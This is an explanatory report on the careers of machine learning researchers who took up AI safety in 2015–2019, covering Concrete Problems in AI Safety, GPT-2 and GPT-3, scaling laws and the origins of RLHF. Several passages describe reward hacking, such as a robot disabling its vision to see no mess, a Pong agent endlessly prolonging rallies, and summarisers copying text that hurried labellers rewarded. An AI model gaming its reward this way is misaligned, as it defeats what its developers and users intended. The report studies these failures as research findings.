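# Where the machine learning researchers recruited into AI safety in 2015–2019 ended up

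## Who was drawn into AI safety from machine learning between 2015 and 2019?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by pursuing the wrong goals or through misuse. Until the mid-2010s, its best-known advocates were philosophers and independent writers who did not build AI systems. Between 2015 and 2019, a few dozen researchers and engineers who did build them took up the subject. They worked in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some now run AI companies or advise governments, and others became professors or started research organisations. Experts still disagree about whether their work made AI safer or mostly made powerful AI arrive sooner.

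Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the researchers' motive. The same piece of work can fit both labels. For example, a speech recogniser that stops failing on unfamiliar accents is less likely to do harm and is also more capable. Much of the later dispute concerns work that fits both labels, on a far larger scale.

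### Why machine learning researchers took an interest

The change came with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. By 2016 it had brought fast progress in image recognition, speech and games, and companies had begun to use these systems outside the laboratory.

Dario Amodei had worked at the Chinese company Baidu and then at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. In *Transcript*, an interview by Conn (2016) for the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, he said he was struck that the systems were both accurate and brittle. A recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms did very well on that kind of speech but terribly on accents or noise. Google's photo software had classified people of colour as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and collecting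 rewards. Google had just announced that it was using this method to control power in its data centres. A program that acts on physical equipment has more ways to do damage, most of them mundane.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues made this argument more generally. They expected accidents to matter more as reinforcement learning spread, as systems worked in more complicated surroundings, and as people gave them more control. When a system only makes recommendations, a person can catch its mistakes, but that check may be missing when a system runs an industrial process. They thought their colleagues had neglected some of these problems because a program has to be fairly sophisticated before it can exploit a flaw in its objective in a dangerous way, and until recently few programs had been.

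None of this requires superintelligence, by design. Amodei had read the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about machines smarter than people. He found them "quite thought provoking" but held that researchers should for now stick to systems like those that already existed. Many in the field did not want to engage with the longer-term worry. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed speakers insisting that talks should cover only short-term issues, then describing their own research on control, transparency and bias. AI safety could recruit these people if it was presented as a set of machine learning problems.

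The two most important organisations were DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, and OpenAI, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2015 to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2017) looked for industry groups that were explicitly working towards transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It settled on these two (a third, Vicarious, published too little for the funder to judge). Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI for the sake of safety, but noted publicly that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the technology. Researchers who joined OpenAI for the sake of safety were therefore joining an organisation that mainly did capabilities research.

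### The routes in

The period began with new funding. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy saw the resulting call for proposals as an important step for a very young field and added $1.2 million, as Carrier Management (2015) reported. On 1 July the institute named 37 winning teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million (Kumar 2015: *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Three of the projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, tried to get AI systems to learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. Others dealt with economics, autonomous weapons or policy. Several winners were senior academics with long-established research programmes, such as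 Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American AI association, so a grant does not by itself show that someone changed field.

Researchers could also enter AI safety through universities. In 2016, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where doctoral students could train in safety research.

The companies were hiring too. Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in the summer of 2016. DeepMind had by then published safety work with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Paul Christiano, who came from Berkeley, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. By 2018, the field was recruiting openly. Olsson (2018) wrote *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, a guide for software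 engineers who wanted to enter AI safety. She argued that some of the field's questions needed coding experiments more than abstract mathematics, and that safety teams wanted to hire more engineers. The careers charity 80,000 Hours interviewed her and Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI on its podcast about how to make the same move.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy made its largest grant for AI risk until then, giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work. In the same year Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group around Yudkowsky. It had given the institute only $500,000 the year before because it was not convinced by the institute's approach to safety. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity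 Institute — General Support* (2017) lists just under $2 million for Bostrom's group. OpenAI's $30 million was about five times what the two older safety organisations got together.

The funder wanted influence over OpenAI more than it wanted to buy research. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than organisations that worked only on reducing risk and did not advance the state of the art. It expected that being close to such an organisation would let safety-minded people shape its decisions, and would also make safety a respectable career for good researchers.

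Hoffman argued at the time, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, that OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not working on anything very relevant to superintelligence. If so, presenting their ordinary capabilities work as a road to safe superintelligence would draw attention and money away from the people working on the real problem. Progress over the following decade counts against his premise. But a version of his complaint doesn't depend on it, because an organisation can attract safety money and talent through work that is mostly not about safety.

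### Who counts

The cohort covers researchers and engineers who took up AI safety between 2015 and 2019 while working or training in machine learning. It excludes Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning, and Karnofsky, who was a funder. It also excludes the lawyers and economists among the 2015 grant winners.

"Drawn into" here includes people whom nobody recruited. Olsson's careers guide was meant to recruit its readers, whereas Amodei, by his own account, became interested after watching neural networks fail and then reading what others had written about it. The line between being recruited and coming independently is blurry, because the circle was small and some people in it could hear the case for safety at home. Open Philanthropy disclosed with its grant that Amodei and Christiano, both by then OpenAI researchers, were also its technical advisers and shared a house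 with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

John Schulman is a borderline case. He co-founded OpenAI and worked mainly on reinforcement learning algorithms. He is included because he co-authored a safety agenda in 2016, but he was already working on capabilities, so OpenAI did not divert him from safety research.

A more serious difficulty is choosing whom to look at. Listing the famous names skews the answer because fame depends on how things turned out. Somebody who starts with the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and others left OpenAI to create, will conclude that safety researchers end up building frontier AI. Somebody who starts with the people who wrote well-known safety papers will get the opposite impression. Both methods miss the people who did a few years of decent work and left.

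A closed list is fairer. It is a list of names written down before anyone knew how the careers would go, such as the names on a paper, the members of a team in a given year, or a class of fellows. Everyone on it counts, including those who became obscure. Such lists are still biased, since a company's roster will overrepresent people who like working at companies, but the bias is visible from the start.

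### Six authors, ten years on

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared on 21 June 2016, has six authors from two companies and two universities, who make a convenient fixed group to trace. The paper did more than most to make safety look like ordinary machine learning. It illustrates five problems with an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is quicker (negative side effects) or shut off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The robot also has to learn which objects to throw away without asking their owners every time (scalable oversight), and to try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). The fifth problem, robustness to distributional shift, is whether habits it learned in an office remain safe on a factory floor.

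"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted its problems by where the design goes wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may have the right one but no practical way to check it often, or the system may cause harm while it is learning even though the objective is right. According to Amodei, researchers had already written about several of the problems, but in largely unconnected parts of the literature. The paper's contribution was to collect them, restate them for deep learning and propose experiments.

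*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was also meant to recruit researchers. In OpenAI's post *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman acknowledged that many machine learning researchers doubted how much safety research anyone could do yet, and said they hoped the paper would draw more of them in. The paper's classification of problems was still in use in 2024, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* matched three of its definitions to real cases and looked for what the framework had left out.

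| Author | Employer in June 2016 | Latest known post, with its date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Chief executive of Anthropic (March 2026) |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Anthropic, which he co-founded; interpretability research (2025) |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford University | Faculty member at UC Berkeley; head of the non-profit Transluce (2025) |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Head of the Alignment Research Center; senior technical adviser to a US government AI centre; OpenAI Foundation board member (November 2026) |
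| John Schulman | OpenAI | Chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab (around the start of 2026) |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | Software engineer and generative artist (after 2021) |

The evidence for some of these entries is stronger than for others. Christiano's is the best documented. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists all three roles and places the government one at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, also describes him as head of the research centre. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* names Amodei as Anthropic's chief executive. Olah does interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. In November 2025, evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thanked him and others for help with a document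 for Anthropic staff. That fits with his still being at Anthropic, though at least one of the others thanked was an outsider. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported that Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, stayed briefly, and in February 2025 joined the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* later gave his title there as chief scientist.

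Dan Mané, the least famous of the paper's authors, is very probably Dandelion Mané, who has the same unusual surname and former employer. Protocol Labs' profile, *Dandelion Mane*, describes a philosophy graduate who joined Google Brain as a software engineer working on data visualisation, then went to Protocol Labs to build a system for paying contributors to open-source projects. Verse's *Tyler Hobbs & Dandelion Wist Mané* adds a generative art project with Hobbs. Neither profile mentions AI safety.

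Three of the six, Schulman, Amodei and Christiano, were at OpenAI by March 2017, nine months after the paper came out. Schulman had been there all along. On the latest information, three of the six work at companies that build large AI models, and Schulman's is the only one of those companies that doesn't present safety as its founding purpose. Steinhardt and Christiano work mainly outside such companies, though Christiano also helps to oversee one. Six people are far too few to estimate a rate for anything, and four of them already worked for AI companies when they signed the paper. Still, the list shows that going into safety in 2016 predicts very little about where a person would be ten years later.

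### What a job title leaves out

Knowing every job title that each member of the cohort had held would not be enough to determine whether their work served safety.

Part of the trouble is that solving a safety problem can make a product possible. On scalable oversight, Amodei explained in his 2016 interview that a robot that asked about every object would be safe but useless, and that nobody would sell one. A robot that learned its owner's wishes from a few questions would be less likely to throw away something precious, and people would buy it. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this in the paper, and expected that work on such problems would help the field build more useful and important systems. Christiano's career has the same ambiguity. As an alignment researcher he helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people preferred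 in comparisons, and BetaKit credits that technique with enabling modern chatbots.

Job titles also don't reliably show how much influence someone has over safety. Someone whose job description doesn't mention safety may be the one who insists on delaying a release, and a safety adviser may have no power to insist on anything. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his appointment to the board's safety committee was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is reasonable for individuals too.

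A person's results should be compared with what would have happened had they not acted. The difference is their counterfactual impact. If an engineer from the cohort helped to train a large model, but an equally good engineer would otherwise have taken the job and finished it in the same month, then the first engineer's counterfactual impact on capabilities was close to zero, however important the model. The same reasoning applies to safety work, though it may apply less strongly, since in 2016 a laboratory could find many more people able to improve a neural network than people who wanted to study how it might go wrong. How much less strongly is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from person to person. For example, a founder who persuades investors and colleagues to follow is harder to replace than someone who fills an advertised vacancy.

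In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to ask several questions about its $30 million grant to OpenAI, including whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant and the people who came with it, so an answer has to rest on evidence about what the cohort built and on argument about who else would have built it, and when.

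## What did safety researchers contribute to GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws?

OpenAI's GPT models are language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. The first, in 2018, had a little over 100 million parameters, the numbers a network learns during training. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a paper on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and computation. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's safety team, co-wrote the GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3 papers.

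In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) describes the first GPT as mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Neither of them worked on safety. Ngo was a safety researcher at DeepMind and later worked at OpenAI, and his history of the period is sharply critical of his own field.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child, David Luan, Amodei and Sutskever wrote the GPT-2 paper. According to *Empire of AI* (2025) by Karen Hao, a journalist who interviewed Amodei in 2019, Radford gathered a larger and more varied collection of text, and Amodei and other safety researchers trained a sequence of ever larger models on it. By her account, much of the push to scale up Radford's method came from the safety researchers.

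Amodei led the safety team from 2016 to 2018, then became director of research and later vice-president of research. He wrote in his career summary that he "led the effort to build GPT2 and 3". He still oversaw safety teams, so in 2019 he was working on both safety and capabilities.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest version, with about 124 million parameters, because it was worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI staged the release so that it could stop before releasing a bigger model if people abused a smaller one, and so that outside researchers could study the risks and build detectors in the meantime.

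By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model added little danger from more credible text. A detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought that rate was too low to rely on the detector alone. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

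This is weak evidence that GPT-2 was harmless. People had nine months to misuse it, mostly in smaller versions, and competent propagandists would not have disclosed that they were using it. The release gave better evidence of how long a developer could keep such a model to itself. In August two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model, made with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI's restraint delayed wide access to a model of that size by about six months, but it set a precedent for holding back a model on safety grounds in a field where researchers normally published everything.

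### What the scaling laws say

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's loss changes as it grows. Loss is the average penalty for poor predictions of the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. They trained models with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell along smooth curves called power laws. For parameters, provided that the data are plentiful and training runs to completion, the curve is

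L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary) and N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion. Similar formulas hold for data and for computation. The exponents look tiny, and they mean that each further improvement costs far more than the last.

| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from one doubling | Growth needed to halve the loss |
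| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6% | about 1,500 times |
| Computation, spent optimally | 0.050 | 3% | about 1 million times |

Each row assumes that nothing else is holding the model back. To see what the first row implied for OpenAI, take the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The number of parameters rises from 1.5 billion to 175 billion, a factor of about 117. Raising 117 to the power −0.076 gives 0.70, so the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower. With the paper's constant, the loss falls from about 2.3 to about 1.6. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 10, and a loss of 1.6 means about 1 in 5. (The absolute numbers depend on how one chops the text into tokens, but the 30% does not depend on the constant.)

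That figure is somewhat too generous for the real GPT-3, because its training data did not grow enough. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much data to avoid a penalty, so a model 117 times larger needs about 34 times as much. The training text grew about 14 times, from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report of a discussion among researchers.

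The shape of the network mattered very little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with GPT-2's design. Researchers had spent years designing clever architectures, and this was evidence that, within reason, they would improve performance more by spending the same money on a bigger network.

The paper's estimate of how much larger to make models later needed correcting. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows with computation to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data only to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.4 times larger and give it less than twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict the exponents in the table, where extra data reduces loss faster than extra parameters do. The explanation is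 that larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss with less text and fewer training steps. The same survey links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. They traced part of the discrepancy with the earlier team's result to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a network makes as it learns. Developers normally reduce this rate towards zero by the end of training, but the earlier team had mostly used the same schedule for every run. The loss partway through a long schedule is worse than the final loss of a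 shorter run planned to stop at that point, and this biased the earlier team's fit towards larger models.

DeepMind's researchers tested their recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed GPT-3 and also DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same computation. GPT-3 had seen about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. OpenAI had made it too large for its computing budget and trained it on too little data. The general finding that progress was predictable still held, and developers could now get more progress for the same money.

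Before the scaling laws, a researcher who wanted to spend a hundred times more on a single model could justify it with little more than a hunch. With them, a company can train a series of cheap models, extrapolate from the results, and tell an investor roughly what loss the expensive model will reach. It can also check early on that training is on course, since Kaplan and colleagues found that the first part of a training curve roughly predicts the rest. The findings were, if anything, more useful to rivals. If architecture hardly matters, a competitor needs chips, text and good engineers, all of which a rich company can buy, rather than anybody's secret design.

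However, the formulas predict only loss. They don't predict at what point a model will be able to write working code, or whether anyone will want it. Microsoft, OpenAI's first big investor, also committed its money before the paper came out. Hao reports that researchers flew to Seattle in April 2019 to show Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, because he was the last person at Microsoft holding out against a deal. The demonstration softened his opposition, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer.

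### Who built GPT-3

GPT-3 was far larger than the models to which the researchers had fitted the line, and the loss kept falling much as predicted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a model with ten times as many parameters as any comparable predecessor. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had already built larger models than GPT-2, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. The more striking result was few-shot learning, in which a person puts a few worked examples of a task into the model's input and the model continues the pattern without further training. On a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 85, up from GPT-2's 55. On a trivia test, it answered 64% of questions correctly with no examples and 71% with several.

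The GPT-3 paper lists what each of its 31 authors did. Amodei designed and led the research. Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder, Daniel Ziegler, Wu, Prafulla Dhariwal and Amodei built the models and the system for training them. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that scaling up to a giant model would keep improving performance, and they used the scaling laws to guide decisions about the model's size and data.

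Radford contributed more than his place near the end of the author list suggests. He had first shown that few-shot learning occurs in language models, and he helped collect and filter the training text. Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling up this kind of model and advised several of the others, including Radford. Six more people kept the computer clusters running. At the discussion reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, one participant compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments, which need large teams with very different skills. No one on the list was clearly essential to GPT-3, although Amodei and Radford are the most likely to have been.

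Some GPT-3 researchers studied the model's potential harms. Girish Sastry and Amanda Askell tested whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. Readers were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Ariel Herbert-Voss studied malicious uses, Sandhini Agarwal studied bias, and Gretchen Krueger looked for weaknesses in the paper's policy sections. Jack Clark led this work. It was safety research in a broad sense, but Clark had been a journalist and Askell a philosopher, so neither belongs to the cohort.

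OpenAI did not list people's teams on its papers, so the number of authors who came from safety depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Amodei and Ziegler certainly held safety posts, Ziegler as an engineer on the safety team. A looser test is whether someone had already co-authored one of OpenAI's two papers, from 2017 and 2019, on training systems with human feedback. That adds Brown, Wu and Radford, though Radford's inclusion shows how loose the test is. To see who later joined Anthropic, one can compare the author lists with that of Anthropic's first paper, published in December 2021.

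| Paper | Authors | Clearly held a safety post | Had co-authored a human feedback paper | Authors of Anthropic's first paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling laws (January 2020) | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 31 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The five are Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Henighan. Askell, Clark and Mann bring the total to eight, and Ziegler joined Anthropic later. The counts of safety researchers are minimums, since others may have worked on safety teams without any public record of it.

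Anthropic is now known as a safety company, and half of its early leadership worked on the scaling laws paper, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's safety team wrote it. Kaplan, one of the paper's two lead authors, was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and he and McCandlish measured how performance improves with scale. But headcounts also understate the safety team's contribution, because Amodei, who was in charge of GPT-3, had come from that team. He chose the direction, and Kaplan and colleagues write that he guided the scaling work throughout.

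### The reasons for scaling

Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". His teams had been using human feedback to train simple simulated agents to do things like a backflip, and these agents could not discuss what people value. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, gave a similar account to Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind. Irving recalled that he and his colleagues had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then thought, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger."

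There is good evidence that the safety researchers did want models good enough to study. In September 2019 OpenAI published experiments that used people's preferences to fine-tune a version of GPT-2. But the same experiments show that some of the research could begin with a model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Wanting a model good enough to study justifies some scaling, but it doesn't obviously justify building the world's largest model as soon as the hardware arrives.

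According to Hao, Amodei told colleagues that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. If powerful models were coming anyway, he argued, a careful developer with a head start would have time to make its models safe before a careless one caught up. Ngo understands that Amodei was also thinking about a lead over China. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, the best training chips of the day, and Amodei wanted to use all of them on one model. At the time, people considered a few dozen chips a large training run.

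Hao writes that many colleagues found the idea absurd, and some argued for growing the model more gradually, which they thought more scientific and predictable. The other leaders backed Amodei for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and chief executive Sam Altman liked the biggest possible bet. A safety argument helped win the decision, but scientific curiosity and commercial ambition were also reasons for it.

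The argument about the lead also had a practical weakness, because a lead gives the leader time for safety only if it keeps quiet and uses that time. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and opened a commercial service based on the model in June, so within weeks its competitors knew what a model of that size could do.

Amodei's other reason was to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Nobody knew what AGI would look like, so he thought OpenAI should study things that presented "at least some of the opportunities and difficulties of AGI", as he told Hao, and learn to handle those first. GPT-2's staged release and the tests of GPT-3's fake news are small examples of this working as intended. Hao objects that the reasoning assumes AGI was inevitable, when OpenAI itself did a great deal to start the race.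 She even claims that only OpenAI could have produced such models. Ngo, who is hardly a defender of the company, thinks she is wrong about that because computing was getting cheaper for everyone, though this leaves open how much sooner OpenAI produced them than others would have.

It is hard to tell how much these reasons influenced anyone. Ngo thinks that people in this position, himself included, can nearly always find an argument that the exciting thing is also the responsible thing. A commenter under his post remembers Amodei staying up late to code when he first discovered machine learning, and saying that he might be really good at it. Such excitement is an ordinary motive and could easily have coexisted with sincere worry about safety.

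OpenAI's safety researchers did not all agree about scaling. Mallaby, referring to the enlargement of GPT-2, wrote that the "aggressive scaling favored by Amodei, Irving, and Christiano" had started a destabilising race. Christiano has since told Ngo that he did not support the scaling, and Ngo believes he went further and opposed the strategy inside the company. Both accounts rest on recollections from years later, and Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. Still, Christiano is better placed than Mallaby to know his own views at the time, and his name is not on the GPT-2, scaling laws or GPT-3 papers.

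### Whether Amodei wanted the scaling laws published

A company affects its rivals much less by building a large model internally than by explaining to them why it worked. Ngo thinks the scaling laws paper did a lot to alert academic researchers to the possibility of AGI. In his original post, he contrasted Amodei with outsiders who had kept quiet about ideas that might speed up AI, and wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even this paper.

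Ngo later withdrew the charge. A commenter pointed to evidence that OpenAI had withheld the results for about six months. The commenter had also heard from a "well-placed source" some years earlier that Amodei had opposed publication, and asked whether Ngo knew otherwise. Ngo didn't, and had inferred Amodei's attitude because Amodei led the team and was the senior author. He was still puzzled that a paper could come out against its leader's wishes, and suspected that the source was being kind to Amodei, but he agreed that his claim was no longer strong enough to keep.

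That was the right decision, although it leaves the matter open. The report of Amodei's opposition is second-hand and anonymous. The six-month delay is better evidence that somebody at OpenAI saw a reason to wait, but the company could have waited either to protect its commercial lead or because it was worried about a race. The delay also means the results date from about the middle of 2019, when OpenAI was preparing to build GPT-3. While the results were secret, only OpenAI could use them. Once the GPT-3 paper appeared, any competitor could see that scaling worked without having read the formulas.

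## How did training on human feedback go from a safety project to ChatGPT?

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. Five years later, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off a commercial race in AI. People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, and therefore about how much blame the safety project deserves for the race.

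### The original purpose

Paul Christiano, who led much of the work, explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and train it to take actions they would rate highly. He also expected simple versions of this to run into problems, perhaps fatal ones, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too fast for anyone to stop it.

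Christiano wanted to repair the flaws in training on human feedback. One of his proposed repairs was iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help with tasks that are too hard for them alone, and the next system learns from the results. But every repair he had in mind needed a system that could learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so they weren't interested in the method's deeper flaws. He decided to get the basic method working first, so that people would have a reason to study where it failed.

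### How RLHF works

A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than people could watch and grade. With RLHF, people judge a small sample, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and grades the rest.

First, the system produces two outputs for the same task, such as two summaries of an article, and a person picks the better one. People compare outputs more consistently than they score them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that when they asked for ratings from 1 to 10, good raters used the scale differently from one another and their standards drifted as the model changed.

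Next, the reward model learns to give each output a score, r. The gap between two scores should predict which output a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model scores summary A at 2 and summary B at 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%, that a person will prefer A. If the person chose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores would not change the probability. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

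Finally, the system itself trains by reinforcement learning to produce outputs with high scores. For language models, researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability that the original model would write this output, p_new is the probability that the model in training would write it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, an output that has become 1,000 times more likely loses about 0.69 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on fairly normal text, so its scores for strange text are unreliable. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to sound positive without the penalty, it wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

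### Backflips and video games

Christiano first considered using computer-generated feedback to show that a system could learn from a practical amount of feedback. Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. This led to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project with DeepMind. Of its authors, Amodei, Jan Leike and Miljan Martic belong to the cohort, and so probably does Tom Brown, though he gave no employer on the paper. The other two were interested in AI safety earlier. According to *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's history of the period, Shane Legg gave talks about the dangers of AI before he co-founded DeepMind, and Christiano was doing significant alignment research by 2013. Christiano is therefore a borderline member of the cohort, because he was already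 interested in alignment when he joined a machine learning company.

The paper cites a long line of earlier work on learning from people's preferences. Its contribution was to make the idea practical for modern deep learning by reducing the amount of human feedback required. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to say which was better. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true score.

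The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score. An untrained agent seldom overtakes another car by accident, so the real score gave it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

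These tests all used tasks that already had a score, but the method was meant for tasks without one. The researchers therefore also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time. Anybody can recognise a good backflip, but it would be hard to define one with a formula and harder still to demonstrate one in the robot's body. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time.

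The paper also recorded an early failure. When the agent learned from comparisons collected only at the start of training, it sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points or scoring any, so the same rally went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what mattered, and the agent optimised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

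### Summaries, and what happens when the reward is pushed too far

Christiano thought language was the most important setting for studying alignment, and in mid-2017 he built a prototype with Alec Radford's help. It used an older kind of network and didn't look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He planned to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. In 2018 he started a larger team to train language models this way.

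That team wrote the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Making the model write in a particular style was easy. After training on 5,000 comparisons, it wrote cheerful continuations of a story that labellers (the people paid to make the comparisons) preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

The training worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 comparisons, the model became what the researchers called a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the source but learned to skip irrelevant openings. The researchers hadn't wanted this, but labellers rewarded it. Labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, though they liked the first three sentences of the post slightly better still. The researchers suspected that labellers in a hurry were checking whether a summary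 was copied, since copied sentences are usually accurate. Copying did improve accuracy. Of 30 summaries of Reddit posts, 26 were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model.

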